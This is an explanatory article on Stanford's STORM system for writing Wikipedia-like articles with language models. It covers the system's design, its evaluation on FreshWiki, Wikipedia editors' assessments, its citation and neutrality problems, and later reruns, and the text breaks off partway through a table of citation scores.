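# STORM, Stanford's system for writing Wikipedia-like articles with language models

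## What is STORM, and how does it write an article?

STORM is a research system that takes a topic, searches the web for material on it, and writes a long, Wikipedia-style article with citations. The name stands for "Synthesis of Topic Outlines through Retrieval and Multi-perspective Question Asking". Yijia Shao, Yucheng Jiang, Theodore Kanell, Peter Xu, Omar Khattab and Monica Lam built it at Stanford University, where it is listed as a project of the Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL). Their 2024 paper, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, describes the design and first tests. They presented it in June 2024 in Mexico City at NAACL, a leading conference on language technology.

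The authors meant the system to help a human writer get started. In the notes to their software package, *STORM*, they warn that its articles are not ready for publication and often need a lot of editing. They also put the words "Not for Publication on Wikipedia" in the title of their research page on a Wikimedia site, as Bayer points out in *STORM*, an August 2024 review for *The Signpost*, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers.

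### Why the research comes first

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply to a user's instruction, called a prompt. The model retains a great deal from its training, but when a user simply asks it for an encyclopedia article, the result tends to be thin on detail and partly invented. Researchers call the inventions hallucinations. In *Knowledge Curation*, a 2024 Stanford lecture, Shao, Jiang and Lam link this problem to obscure subjects, events after the model's training ended, and private documents the model never saw.

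The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search fetches documents, software adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them instead of from memory alone. This works well when somebody already has a question. In *Knowledge Curation*, a later version of the lecture, Lam and Jiang (2025) say that this kind of question answering deals with "known unknowns", the things a person knows they don't know. Someone about to write a whole article cannot search for sides of the subject they have never heard of. Shao and colleagues note that a plain search on the topic also misses much of what the writer needs.

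Teachers of writing call the research and planning that a writer does before drafting "pre-writing", a term Shao and colleagues borrow from a 1965 article by D. Gordon Rohman. In STORM's pre-writing stage, the system receives a topic *t*, collects a set of references *R* and produces an outline *O*, which is a list of headings and subheadings. In the writing stage, it uses *t*, *R* and *O* to produce the article, a sequence of sentences that each cite documents from *R*. Most of what is new in STORM is in the pre-writing stage.

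Earlier programs for generating Wikipedia text had mostly avoided that stage, or kept the job small enough that it hardly mattered. In 2018, Peter Liu and colleagues treated the task as summarizing documents that someone had already gathered. Angela Fan and Claire Gardent generated full articles in 2022, but only biographies, and they supplied the outline. The WebBrain project of 2023 found its own sources on any subject but wrote only a single paragraph. The same year, Nishant Balepur and colleagues also stopped at a paragraph, within one domain and from given references. The closest forerunner is much older. In 2009, Christina Sauper and Regina Barzilay produced full articles without a ready-made outline or reference list, but only in two domains. STORM drops all of these restrictions and is meant to write a full article on any subject, given only the topic's name.

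The researchers who built STORM made this comparison, and they chose features on which their system differs from the rest. But Bayer, who follows research on Wikipedia closely, reached much the same view and called STORM the most advanced system of its kind published by then. Others also saw the gap. Six days after the first version of the STORM paper appeared, a group from Peking University and Huawei published a benchmark for full-length articles on recent events. They supplied a set of retrieved web pages for each event, so much of the searching was still done before the task began.

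### Better questions

In pre-writing, STORM gets a language model to ask good questions and then looks up the answers. Without help, a model asks poor questions. Lam and Jiang show this by prompting a model to ask 30 questions about the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics. The examples they show are when it was held, where it was held, and how many countries took part. These are a layperson's questions, and one short news report would answer them all. An event planner, in the paper's example, might ask about the transportation arrangements and the budget. Lam and Jiang think "brute force" does not solve this problem, so requesting a longer list of questions is not enough.

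STORM is based on two hypotheses. The first is that diverse perspectives lead to varied questions. Its developers support this with an analogy to stakeholder theory in business studies, which holds that the various people with an interest in a company care about different sides of it. The second is that in-depth questions require iterative research, because a person reads an answer, understands the subject a little better, and only then sees what to ask next. This hypothesis draws on a theory of question asking that Ashwin Ram published in 1991.

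Both ideas are plausible accounts of how people learn. To test whether they also apply to a language model, the researchers removed each component in turn and measured how much worse the outlines became.

### From a topic to a set of perspectives

STORM first looks at how Wikipedia covers closely related topics. It prompts the model to recommend pages on them. In Lam and Jiang's example, the pages for the opening ceremony are those on the 2020 Summer Olympics and the 2018 Winter Olympics. STORM then uses Wikipedia's API to fetch the table of contents of each page that exists, and joins these tables into one text.

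STORM puts that text into a second prompt and asks the model to select a group of Wikipedia editors who will write the article together. Each imagined editor represents a different "perspective, role, or affiliation", and the model adds a line on what that editor will focus on. One editor for the ceremony is an economist, who will look at topics such as the effects on the national economy. These descriptions are called perspectives, and a user can also write them by hand.

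The tables of contents show the model what articles of this type usually cover. If Wikipedia's pages on past Games have sections on cost or security, the model may propose an editor who focuses on those subjects. But the model has little to work from when Wikipedia has few pages on related topics, and the new article may neglect the same parts of the subject that existing pages do.

The program keeps the first *N* perspectives and, for every topic, adds a "basic fact writer" before them to cover the basic facts broadly. Without this perspective, the article might explain the economics of the ceremony but leave out its date.

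### The simulated conversations

STORM then simulates a separate conversation for each perspective between a Wikipedia writer and a topic expert. A language model plays both roles, using a different prompt for each. The expert is useful because it has access to a search engine.

One round of the conversation goes as follows.

1. The model in the writer's role receives the topic, its perspective and the conversation so far, and produces one question. The prompt forbids it to repeat itself. When it has nothing more to ask, it is to thank the expert, which ends the conversation.
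2. A second prompt turns the question into search queries, since a complicated question seldom works well as a search. The wording is homely: the model must say what it would type into the search box on Google.
3. The program runs the queries and discards results from websites that its source filter rejects.
4. The model in the expert's role writes an answer from the results that remain. The prompt asks it to be as informative as possible and to make sure the gathered information supports every sentence.
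5. The program adds the question and answer to the conversation, and the sources to *R*.

Both Stanford lectures illustrate this with the ceremony. The writer asks for a list of the participating countries, and the expert's answer mentions that athletes from over 90 countries will enter the stadium "in a specific order". The writer then asks how that order is determined. The first question is as basic as any that direct prompting produces. The follow-up is better, and it depends on a detail the writer could not have known before the expert answered.

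In the paper's experiments *N* was 5 and *M*, the maximum number of rounds, was also 5. With the basic fact writer that makes six conversations, and the ceiling on questions follows from a formula in the authors' guide to the code, *STORM*:

*M* × (*N* + 1) = 5 × 6 = 30

STORM therefore asks at most 30 questions to research an entire article, the same number that Lam and Jiang requested in a single prompt. It divides the questions among six points of view and lets each question build on the answers before it. It may run more than 30 searches, because a single question can yield several queries.

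The six conversations run in parallel, so the economist's questions cannot build on anything the basic fact writer has learned. This keeps the points of view separate, but the conversations may repeat or contradict one another. Bayer lists repetitive content and conflicts between the "experts" among the problems that Co-STORM, the successor in which a person can join the conversation, was meant to reduce.

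### What the source filter keeps out

Shao and colleagues write that STORM grounds its answers in "trusted sources" and removes untrustworthy ones with a rule-based filter that follows Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources. Bayer read the released code and found that the filter is much simpler than this description suggests. It drops a search result only if a particular Wikipedia list labels the website "generally unreliable", "deprecated" or "blacklisted".

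The list, Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, summarizes editors' conclusions about publications they have discussed repeatedly. "Generally unreliable" means that editors should normally not use the source. Deprecation is stricter. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, it generally prohibits editors from citing the source, and a 2017 decision about the *Daily Mail* set the pattern for later cases. Blacklisting blocks a source outright, usually because of spam.

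The filter removes only publications with a bad reputation among Wikipedia's editors. Most websites have never been argued over repeatedly on Wikipedia, so they do not appear on the list, and a company's promotional page or an obscure blog will normally pass. The filter also does not check whether a page from a respectable site is about the right subject. Under Wikipedia's guideline, a source needs much more than the absence of a bad record. Bayer found in his own trials that this was a significant limitation for anyone who wanted to base a real Wikipedia article on the output. He suggested restricting the search to an academic engine such as Google Scholar, but one of the authors had pointed out that journal paywalls would be an obstacle.

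The filter can also be too strict, though this probably does less harm. Wikipedia's editors warn in their list that context matters a great deal and that a generally unreliable source may still be useful, but a fixed rule cannot take context into account.

In the experiments, STORM could use Wikipedia pages as sources, except for the human-written article on its topic. The researchers excluded that article because STORM could otherwise have copied the text they wanted to compare with its article. STORM's article on the 2022 Crimean Bridge explosion, for example, cites Wikipedia's page about the bridge.

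### From conversations to an article

After the conversations, STORM has up to 30 questions with their answers and a set of sources, but no structure for the article. It makes the outline in two passes. In the first, the model drafts an outline from the topic alone. Shao and colleagues find that such a draft is typically general but well organized. In the second, STORM prompts the model to improve the draft using information from the conversations.

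The opening ceremony shows why both passes are useful. It took place in February 2022, the month the researchers chose as the start of their test data because they wanted pages written or heavily revised after the models' training had ended. A model can therefore draft an outline only from its knowledge of earlier ceremonies. It may well propose sections on the venue and the parade of nations, which nearly every such ceremony has, but anything specific to 2022 has to come from the conversations.

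STORM then writes the article section by section, following the outline. In the tests it gathered about 100 different sources per topic, usually too much text to fit into the language model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. STORM therefore selects sources for each section with Sentence-BERT, a model that converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. STORM compares the embedding of the section's title and subheadings with those of the sources and gives the closest matches to the language model, which writes the section with citations.

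The outline therefore determines both the order of the article and which sources the model is given while writing each section. A vague heading tends to bring in loosely related material, and a useful source that matches no heading may never be used.

STORM writes the sections in parallel, each without reference to the others, so they inevitably repeat some material. The program therefore joins the sections and prompts the model to delete repetition from the full text. A final prompt produces a summary of the article, which becomes the lead, the introduction at the top of a Wikipedia page.

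The clean-up misses some repetition. Shao and colleagues print one complete STORM article, about the rock drummer Taylor Hawkins, and three separate passages in it mention that Brian May and Roger Taylor of Queen were guests on the records of his side project, the Coattail Riders.

### Models, settings and cost

STORM is a program that calls language models many times, and its developers did not train a model for it. They wrote it with DSPy, a Stanford framework for building software out of such calls, and their prompts contained instructions but no worked examples. They ran the models at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which leaves some randomness in the output, so two runs on the same topic can produce different questions and different articles.

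STORM used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for its research. The first, gpt-3.5-turbo, asked the questions, and the second, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, handled the remaining steps. The paper also scores outlines that GPT-4 drafted and refined, but the questions behind them still came from GPT-3.5. For the final text, the paper reports results with GPT-4 only, because GPT-3.5 did not stay faithful to its sources when it wrote with citations. STORM ran its searches through the programming interface of You.com, a web search company, and its articles could run to at most 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.

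Users can change any of these choices. The released code has four modules, which collect information, generate the outline, write the article and polish it, and a user can assign a different model to each kind of task. The authors advise using a cheap, fast model for the conversations and a stronger one for the article, since in their experience weak models are bad at writing text with citations. By September 2024, the example in their package notes used GPT-3.5 for the conversations and GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, for the outline and the article. The package could also search Bing, Google, DuckDuckGo and several other services, or documents that the user supplied.

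Bayer reports that one of STORM's authors estimated in mid-2024 that a typical article cost about 84 cents with GPT-4, including search fees. Users can spend less by reducing the number of perspectives or rounds, though the authors warn that this may make the outline less comprehensive.

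## Does STORM write better articles than simpler methods?

STORM calls a language model dozens of times for each article, which is only worthwhile if simpler methods do worse. Shao and colleagues compared it with three such methods. In Direct Gen, the model writes an outline and expands it into an article without searching. RAG searches once on the topic, and the model uses the results to write an outline or the whole article. Outline-driven RAG (oRAG) gets its outline in the same way, then searches again for each section title and writes the article section by section.

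The comparison with oRAG is the most informative because oRAG also uses a search engine, an outline and section-by-section writing. Any lead STORM has over it therefore comes mostly from the perspectives and simulated conversations.

### The FreshWiki articles

Shao and colleagues wanted to compare each generated article with a good human-written one on the same topic. But language models train on Wikipedia, and a model that had seen the human article could reproduce parts of it from memory. The researchers therefore built a dataset, FreshWiki, from pages that people had written or heavily revised after the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. They took the 100 most-edited English pages of each month from February 2022 to September 2023. They selected pages by edits instead of creation date because most Wikipedia articles are short or poor when they first appear. From these, they kept pages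 that ORES, an automatic quality scorer for Wikipedia, rated B-class or better, and dropped lists and pages without subsections. Only about 3% of Wikipedia's pages are B-class or better.

For the tests, the researchers randomly chose 100 articles under 3,000 words, roughly the limit they had set for STORM's output. These articles average 2,159 words, 8.4 sections and 90 references. The researchers used only the plain text, without tables or images.

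Pages with that many edits tend to be about things in the news. The topics the paper mentions include a typhoon, an earthquake, a Taylor Swift album and LK-99, a material once claimed to be a room-temperature superconductor. The web has plenty of material on all of these, so the results may not hold for obscure subjects. The protection against memorized text is also incomplete. One test topic is Lahaina, the Hawaiian town that burned in August 2023. Wikipedia had a page on the town long before the fire, so a model could have learned the older version.

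Later models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have trained on every article in FreshWiki. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) lists the end of training data as October 2023 for GPT-4o-mini and December 2023 for GPT-4o, both after the dataset's last month. Shao, Jiang and colleagues published their code in *FreshWiki Dataset* so that others could repeat the collection at later dates. In *RAPID*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same method to build FreshWiki-2024, which covers January to December 2024 and is already too old for models trained since.

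Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, instead chose 100 pages created between March and December 2025 that had passed Wikipedia's "Good Article" review by human editors. They plan to keep updating the set. Repeating the original selection method now requires a different scorer, because LiftWing has replaced ORES (Reeves and Simperl, 2025, *Machines in the Margins*). The method should also work in other languages, since nothing about it is specific to English (*Wikimedia data for AI*, 2024).

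### How to score an outline

A full-length article is hard to evaluate, so Shao and colleagues also scored the outlines on their own. Their main measure, heading soft recall, gives credit for headings that mean nearly the same as the human ones. It begins with a "soft count" for each heading in a set. A heading unlike all the others counts as 1, and a heading that resembles others counts for less:

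count of a heading = 1 ÷ (the sum of its similarities to every heading in the set, itself included)

The similarities come from Sentence-BERT embeddings, and a heading's similarity to itself is 1. The soft size of a set, written "card", is the sum of its counts. With *G* for the human article's headings and *P* for the outline's:

card(*G* ∩ *P*) = card(*G*) + card(*P*) − card(*G* ∪ *P*)

heading soft recall = card(*G* ∩ *P*) ÷ card(*G*)

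Suppose the human-written article has the headings History and Reception, and the outline has only Background. The similarity is 0.8 between History and Background and 0 between all other pairs.

- The human set has size 1 + 1 = 2, and the outline has size 1.
- In the union, History and Background each count 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.56, and Reception counts 1. The union's size is 2.11.
- The overlap is 2 + 1 − 2.11 = 0.89.
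- The recall is 0.89 ÷ 2 = 0.44.

An outline with the exact heading History would have scored 0.5, so Background earns almost full credit.

Gu and colleagues object that the measure lacks normalization, which can inflate the scores. The formula can indeed give a recall above 100%. If the human article has one heading, Reception, and the outline has Reviews and Awards, each with a similarity of 0.5 to Reception and 0 to each other, the recall is 1.17, or 117%. Several headings that are each fairly similar to one in the human article can raise an outline's score, and unrelated headings don't lower it.

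The other measure, heading entity recall, is the share of named people, places and things in the human-written article's headings that also appear in the outline. It rewards specific knowledge of the topic. But many headings, such as "Background", contain no names, and Gu and colleagues note that some articles may have no names in any of their headings, which leaves nothing to score.

### Outline results

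Shao and colleagues added another method to this test, RAG-expand, which searches for the section titles in RAG's outline and has the model revise the outline using what it finds. All scores are percentages.

| Method | GPT-3.5, soft recall | GPT-3.5, entity recall | GPT-4, soft recall | GPT-4, entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Gen | 80.23 | 32.39 | 87.66 | 34.78 |
| RAG and oRAG | 73.59 | 33.85 | 89.55 | 42.38 |
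| RAG-expand | 74.40 | 33.85 | 91.36 | 43.53 |
| STORM | 86.26 | 40.52 | 92.73 | 45.91 |
| STORM without perspectives | 84.49 | 40.12 | 92.39 | 42.70 |
| STORM without conversations | 77.97 | 31.98 | 88.75 | 39.30 |

STORM scores highest on every measure, but the size of its lead depends on the model. With GPT-3.5, its soft recall is 6 points higher than that of the next best method, Direct Gen, which does no research. The researchers think unorganized search results made outlining harder for the weaker model. With GPT-4, STORM's soft recall is only 1.4 points higher than RAG-expand's. That difference is statistically significant, but STORM's lead on entity recall with GPT-4 is not.

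GPT-4 writing from memory also scored higher on soft recall than GPT-3.5 using STORM (87.66 against 86.26), so for general headings, a better model helped about as much as better research. Research mattered more for names, where STORM with GPT-3.5 was ahead by almost 6 points.

The last two rows of the table show variants of STORM that test the two hypotheses behind it, one about diverse perspectives and the other about iterative research. In one variant, the researchers left the perspective out of the prompt that generates questions. In the other, the model wrote all its questions at once, before reading any answers. The total number of questions stayed the same.

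Removing the conversations lowered soft recall far more than removing the perspectives did, by 8.3 points against 1.8 with GPT-3.5 and by 4.0 against 0.3 with GPT-4. Without conversations, STORM did worse than Direct Gen when both used GPT-3.5, and worse than plain RAG when both used GPT-4. This is good evidence that iterative research helps. The evidence for perspectives is weaker, although they helped GPT-4 cover 3.2 points more of the named entities. Full STORM also found about 100 different sources per topic, compared with 54 without perspectives and 40 without conversations. Most of the additional sources evidently did little to improve the headings, though they may have added detail to the text under them.

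### Article results

The researchers measured how much the complete articles, all written by GPT-4, overlapped with the human versions. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-L compares sequences of words in the same order, and entity recall counts the named entities from the human version that reappear. They also had Prometheus, an open model built for grading text, score each article from 1 to 5 on a rubric they had developed with two experienced Wikipedia editors.

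| Measure | Direct Gen | RAG | oRAG | STORM | STORM without outline stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 25.62 | 28.52 | 44.26 | 45.82 | 26.77 |
| ROUGE-L | 12.63 | 13.18 | 16.51 | 16.70 | 12.77 |
| Entity recall | 5.08 | 7.57 | 12.57 | 14.10 | 7.39 |
| Interest | 2.87 | 3.14 | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.33 |
| Organization | 4.60 | 4.22 | 4.79 | 4.82 | 4.87 |
| Relevance | 3.10 | 3.05 | 4.09 | 4.45 | 3.35 |
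| Coverage | 4.16 | 4.08 | 4.70 | 4.88 | 4.37 |

On their project page, Shao and colleagues state that STORM beats the baselines "across all automatic metrics". This is true, but only four of its seven leads over oRAG are statistically significant: entity recall, interest, relevance and coverage. ROUGE-1 rises by almost 16 points from RAG to oRAG, the largest gain in the table, and by another 1.6 from oRAG to STORM. Most of the improvement over a single-search article therefore comes from writing section by section from an outline, which oRAG also does.

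The last column supports the same conclusion. Here the model wrote the article from the simulated conversations without an outline, and most of the scores fell back to about RAG's level. Shao and colleagues write that performance deteriorated on all metrics, but in their table organization rose slightly, from 4.82 to 4.87. An article written in one go is probably shorter and easier to keep in order. Prometheus may also have been poor at judging organization, since it gave even Direct Gen 4.60 out of 5.

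There are other reasons for caution about these grades. The researchers acknowledge that a language model may overrate machine-written text. They also had to trim every article to 2,000 words to fit it into Prometheus, and Gu and colleagues consider this trimming a serious threat to fairness. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the next version of Prometheus gave human-written Wikipedia articles low marks for interest and organization, apparently because the text still contained stray markup and broken tables. Light formatting raised the marks notably.

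### Reruns with newer models

Two groups have since repeated the comparison with oRAG as part of testing their own systems, and their results conflict.

Gu and colleagues compared the methods on FreshWiki-2024 with three newer models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max), using the same Google search service for every method. With all three models, STORM beat oRAG on both ROUGE scores, entity recall and all four grades. Some of the gaps were much wider than in the original paper. With GPT-4o, for example, STORM's ROUGE-1 score was 40.56 and oRAG's was 31.01.

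Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the original FreshWiki and got the opposite result. Their RAG baseline, which has the same design as oRAG, beat STORM on ROUGE-1 (47.43 to 43.51) and entity recall (16.18 to 13.37). It also beat STORM on both measures on WikiStart, their new set of short Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged for expansion. However, the baseline used full web pages the researchers had scraped, while STORM used the You.com search service. The baseline's FreshWiki articles were also about 10% longer, which helps on measures that only count how much of the human article reappears. Gu and colleagues' comparison was fairer because they held the search engine constant. Still, Yu and colleagues' result suggests that better source material can matter more than better questions.

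STORM's outlines did less well in the rerun. Gu and colleagues replaced soft recall with exact matching of section titles and measured precision, the share of generated titles that appear in the human article. With GPT-4o, STORM found slightly more of the human titles than RAG did (11.1% against 10.3%), but its precision was lower (3.7% against 5.1%). The pattern was the same with the other two models. Under exact matching, "Background" doesn't count as a match for "History", but the result suggests that STORM gets some of its recall by proposing a lot of headings, which soft recall can't show.

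The rerun also exposed a weakness in STORM's선 first step, which chooses perspectives before searching for anything about the topic itself. Given *Vultures 1*, an album released in 2024, STORM took the title to be about the birds, and its imagined editors researched vultures. RAPID, the system Gu and colleagues proposed, first searches to establish what the topic is. Their ten volunteers compared the two systems' articles on 20 topics and preferred RAPID's 27 times and STORM's 13 times. *GEIS* (2026) reports that another newer method outscored STORM by 5.6 points on structure and 2.2 on content.

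Gu and colleagues counted an average of 88 model calls and about 61,000 tokens per STORM article, compared with 14 calls and 24,000 tokens for oRAG. STORM also took longer, at 163 seconds versus 110.

### The Wikipedia editors' verdict

Shao and colleagues also recruited ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits and more than a year of experience. Three had been editing for over 15 years. The researchers picked 20 topics at random from the test set and assigned the STORM and oRAG articles on each topic to two editors, for 40 comparisons in all. The editors saw each article beside excerpts from its sources and rated it from 1 to 7 on five criteria, with 4 or more meaning good quality.

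| Criterion | oRAG, average | STORM, average | oRAG, rated 4 or more | STORM, rated 4 or more | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.63 | 4.03 | 57.5% | 70.0% | 0.077 |
| Organization | 3.25 | 4.00 | 45.0% | 70.0% | 0.005 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.15 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 0.347 |
| Coverage | 3.58 | 4.00 | 57.5% | 67.5% | 0.084 |
| Verifiability | 3.85 | 3.80 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.843 |

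The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference in ratings at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Only the difference in organization meets that standard, and it does so comfortably, even allowing for the five criteria tested. The paper's abstract also highlights the 10-point gain in coverage, but with a *p*-value of 0.084, that gain could well be due to chance. Verifiability did not improve.

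The editors preferred STORM's article 26 times and oRAG's 14 times. If each choice had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. So an overall preference for STORM is likely but not firmly established.

The editors often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.221 for organization to 0.388 for verifiability. Such disagreement is more likely to hide real differences than to create false ones, so it does not overturn the result for organization, but 40 comparisons were too few to settle the criteria on which the two methods were closer. The human editors saw the largest difference in organization, where Prometheus gave the two methods almost the same score (4.82 against 4.79).

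STORM's averages are also modest in absolute terms. A 4 for organization means the article has a clear structure and mostly follows it, and 30% of the ratings were below 4. Some editors complained about too many headings and subsections, which fits the low precision that Gu and colleagues later measured.

After the ratings, each editor compared one STORM article with the real Wikipedia page. Overall, the editors considered STORM's articles less informative than the human ones, although a few were impressed and one found more depth in the AI articles.

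They were much more positive about STORM as a tool. All ten agreed that it could help with their own pre-writing, and eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new topic. Seven thought it could be useful to the Wikipedia community, and one disagreed. These are the opinions of ten volunteers in a study of AI-written articles who had not yet used STORM for real editing. The survey also had no question about whether oRAG would have helped them as much.

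### Emotional prose and biased sources

The editors' most frequent complaint was about tone. Seven of the ten described STORM's articles as "emotional" or "unneutral", and the researchers counted 12 such comments, compared with 11 about linking unrelated facts. One editor found the word "significant" 17 times in the article on Lahaina. Another thought the article on Taylor Swift's *Speak Now (Taylor's Version)* was biased in her favor.

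Shao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sources. The web is full of promotional writing, and most of it passes STORM's source filter. Some examples fit this explanation well. An editor who objected to a promotional sentence about the Indian film *Gehraiyaan* conceded that "technically the source says that". The article on Taylor Hawkins twice calls him an "unforgettable icon", both times citing the same source. A Wikipedia editor would normally attribute such a judgment to whoever made it, or leave it out.

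The explanation is probably incomplete, because seventeen uses of "significant" in one article look more like a language model's own habit than something copied from a range of web pages. The researchers ran no test that could separate the two causes, such as giving the model only neutral sources and checking whether the tone improved. They propose retrieving a wider range of viewpoints and adding a step that sifts the collected material, but neither would change how the model itself writes. Neutrality has remained difficult for newer systems too. Ten of the eleven research agents that Wang and colleagues compared with human-written Good Articles scored below 50 out of 100 on it.

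## Do the citations support what the articles say?

A promotional sentence can match its source exactly, as the editor who objected to the *Gehraiyaan* article conceded. Neutrality is therefore separate from the soundness of the citations, which depends on whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the model relied on it when writing.

STORM takes its sources from search results, so nearly all of them should be real pages. This is an advantage over a chatbot that writes from memory, which can invent plausible references.

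It is much harder to establish that a model relied on a source than that the source supports the text. A model may reproduce a fact from its training data and cite a source that happens to agree. STORM adds citations while it writes each section, whereas the two systems that Yu and colleagues compared with it wrote the text first and then looked for matching sources. Citing while writing makes reliance more likely but doesn't prove it. A researcher could test for reliance by altering a fact in a source and checking whether the article changed too. Shao and colleagues did not run this test; they measured support, also called citation faithfulness.

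### Citation recall and citation precision

Their two measures come from a 2023 paper by Tianyu Gao and colleagues. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited sources, taken together, support:

citation recall = supported sentences ÷ all sentences

Citation precision is the share of citations that help:

citation precision = helpful citations ÷ all citations

A citation is helpful only if the sentence's sources together fully support the sentence. The cited source must also either support the sentence alone or be necessary for the group to support it. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to single claims instead of sentences.

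Suppose an article about a museum has five sentences.

- The first cites source A, which supports it.
- The second names the opening year and the architect. It cites A, which has only the year, and B, which has only the architect.
- The third cites A, which supports it fully, and C, which is about a different museum.
- The fourth cites D, which does not support it.
- The fifth has no citation.

Citations support the first three of the five sentences, so the recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Four of the six citations are helpful (one in the first sentence, two in the second and one in the third), so the precision is 4 ÷ 6 = 67%. The uncited sentence lowers the recall but doesn't affect the precision.

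Neither score depends on whether the source is right. Motetti and colleagues checked the citation for a clearly false statement in one of their own system's reports and found that the statement was faithful to the source, which contained the same error.

### The original scores

Shao and colleagues report a citation recall of 84.83% and a citation precision of 85.18% for STORM's articles. They used a small open model, Mistral 7B-Instruct, to judge whether the cited passages entailed each sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the passages are. About 15% of the sentences failed. The paper has no citation scores for oRAG, so these figures can't show whether STORM's research method makes citations better or worse.

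One of the authors then picked ten articles at random and examined every sentence that Mistral had marked as unsupported. Some were fragments, because the software that splits text into sentences makes mistakes at abbreviations such as "et al." Others had no citation. The author judged some to be supported, so Mistral was too strict in places. But the author didn't check the sentences that Mistral had marked as supported, so nobody knows how many of those were actually unsupported. The true recall could be higher or lower than 84.83%.

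The remaining failures fell into three groups. The most common was improper inference, in which the model links pieces of information that the sources do not connect. For example, STORM's article on Lahaina says that religion "has remained the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina" throughout the town's history, but the cited page is about religion in Hawaiian life generally and never mentions Lahaina.

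Another error was inaccurate paraphrasing. The article on the 2022 Crimean Bridge explosion gives June 2020 as the bridge's completion date. According to its source, Wikipedia's page on the bridge, the bridge opened to freight trains on 30 June 2020, six months after the first scheduled passenger train crossed it. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a reader who looks up the source will find the date there.

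STORM also cited irrelevant sources. Its article on LK-99, the supposed superconductor, claims that people have compared the material's performance with the dynamic resolution of video games such as *Battlefield 2042*. The cited source is a guide to the best graphics settings for that game.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the main problems are bad inferences and careless paraphrases, and that STORM rarely invents content. This distinction helps developers because the remedies differ, but it matters less to a reader of the Lahaina article, who reads a claim about the town that isn't in the source.

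### Over-association

The Wikipedia editors noticed a related problem that is harder to measure, over-association, which the paper also calls the red herring fallacy. An article with this problem links facts from different sources, or links a fact to the topic, when the link is not in any source. The Lahaina error is a simple case, contained in one sentence, but the link is often between sentences. An editor who reviewed the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor wanted to remove American polling data and any links to climate change that were not explicit in the sources.

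Checking each sentence against its source can miss a connection that the article implies but no source supports. Suppose an article on a typhoon gives the storm's wind speed, citing a weather agency, and then the share of Americans who worry about climate change, citing a poll. Both sentences match their sources and raise the citation recall, but together they suggest a connection that neither the agency nor the pollster made. Wikipedia's broader standard requires articles to be verifiable and contain no original research, so its editors object to the implied connection as well as to unsupported statements.

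Shao and colleagues examined the 14 comparisons in which an editor preferred oRAG's article to STORM's. They excluded three because the preference didn't match the editor's own ratings. In more than half of the remaining 11, the editor gave STORM the lower score for verifiability. After reading the articles and the editors' comments, the researchers traced these lower scores to over-association and excessive speculation. They think the amount of material STORM collects is part of the problem, since a model given more facts has more opportunities to connect them wrongly.

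That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers examined the comparisons that STORM lost and report no similar analysis of the 26 it won. STORM's average verifiability score across all 40 was almost the same as oRAG's, so it must have scored higher in some of the others. The researchers also did not vary the number of sources to see whether over-association became more frequent.

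A sentence-level check can also miss contradictions, and the article on Taylor Hawkins printed in the paper has at least two. It first calls Heather one of Hawkins's "two younger siblings", citing one source. Two paragraphs later, citing another, it says his "older sister Heather" took care of the family. The article also gives both 2004 and 2005 as the year his band, the Coattail Riders, began. Each statement may be faithful to its own source, but they can't all be true. STORM writes sections in parallel, which could explain the conflicting years because they appear in different sections, but the two descriptions of Heather are in the same section. The final clean-up targets only repetition, so it doesn't address either contradiction.

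### Trials by outside users

Two people who tried STORM on subjects they chose had trouble with the sources it found. Bayer asked for an article on the German Press Council, which has little good coverage online in English. The reference list included pages about the press council of Luxembourg, the German Ethics Council, and Germany's role in the UN Security Council, though he considered it otherwise quite solid. He mainly blames the search engine for returning pages about bodies with similar names, but the model playing the expert should still have rejected them.

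In *STORM at Stanford*, James Trevelyan describes a more disappointing trial. He researches what engineers do at work, which he says differs greatly from what universities teach. He gave STORM three increasingly precise prompts, the last asking for ethnographic studies of engineers, which are based on close observation of people at work. The articles repeated popular ideas about engineering and did not separate peer-reviewed research from hearsay. To support a statement about the importance of communication, STORM cited a website advertising a recruitment agency. It found only one study, whose link didn't work. Trevelyan found the study elsewhere. It was 25 years old, and he judged it superficial.

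The recruitment website may well have supported the sentence that cited it. If so, the sentence would pass a test of citation recall, even though no academic supervisor would accept the source. The broken address shows that even a system that searches the web can give readers a useless link, perhaps because the page has moved.

Trevelyan is openly sceptical of AI, though he writes that he had hoped STORM would find the research and force him to revise a book chapter. None of the chatbots he tried mentioned the research either until he asked for it directly. Anthropic's Claude then produced a literature review that he would give 7 out of 10 as student work. Both trials concern subjects on which the best material is scarce or hard to reach on the open web. FreshWiki's heavily covered news topics would not have exposed this weakness.

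### Later scores for STORM

Three groups have since measured STORM's citations while testing their own systems. All three used newer models and recorded lower scores than the original paper reported.

| Test | Writing model | Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, FreshWiki | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B-Instruct | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, FreshWiki | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 75.7% |
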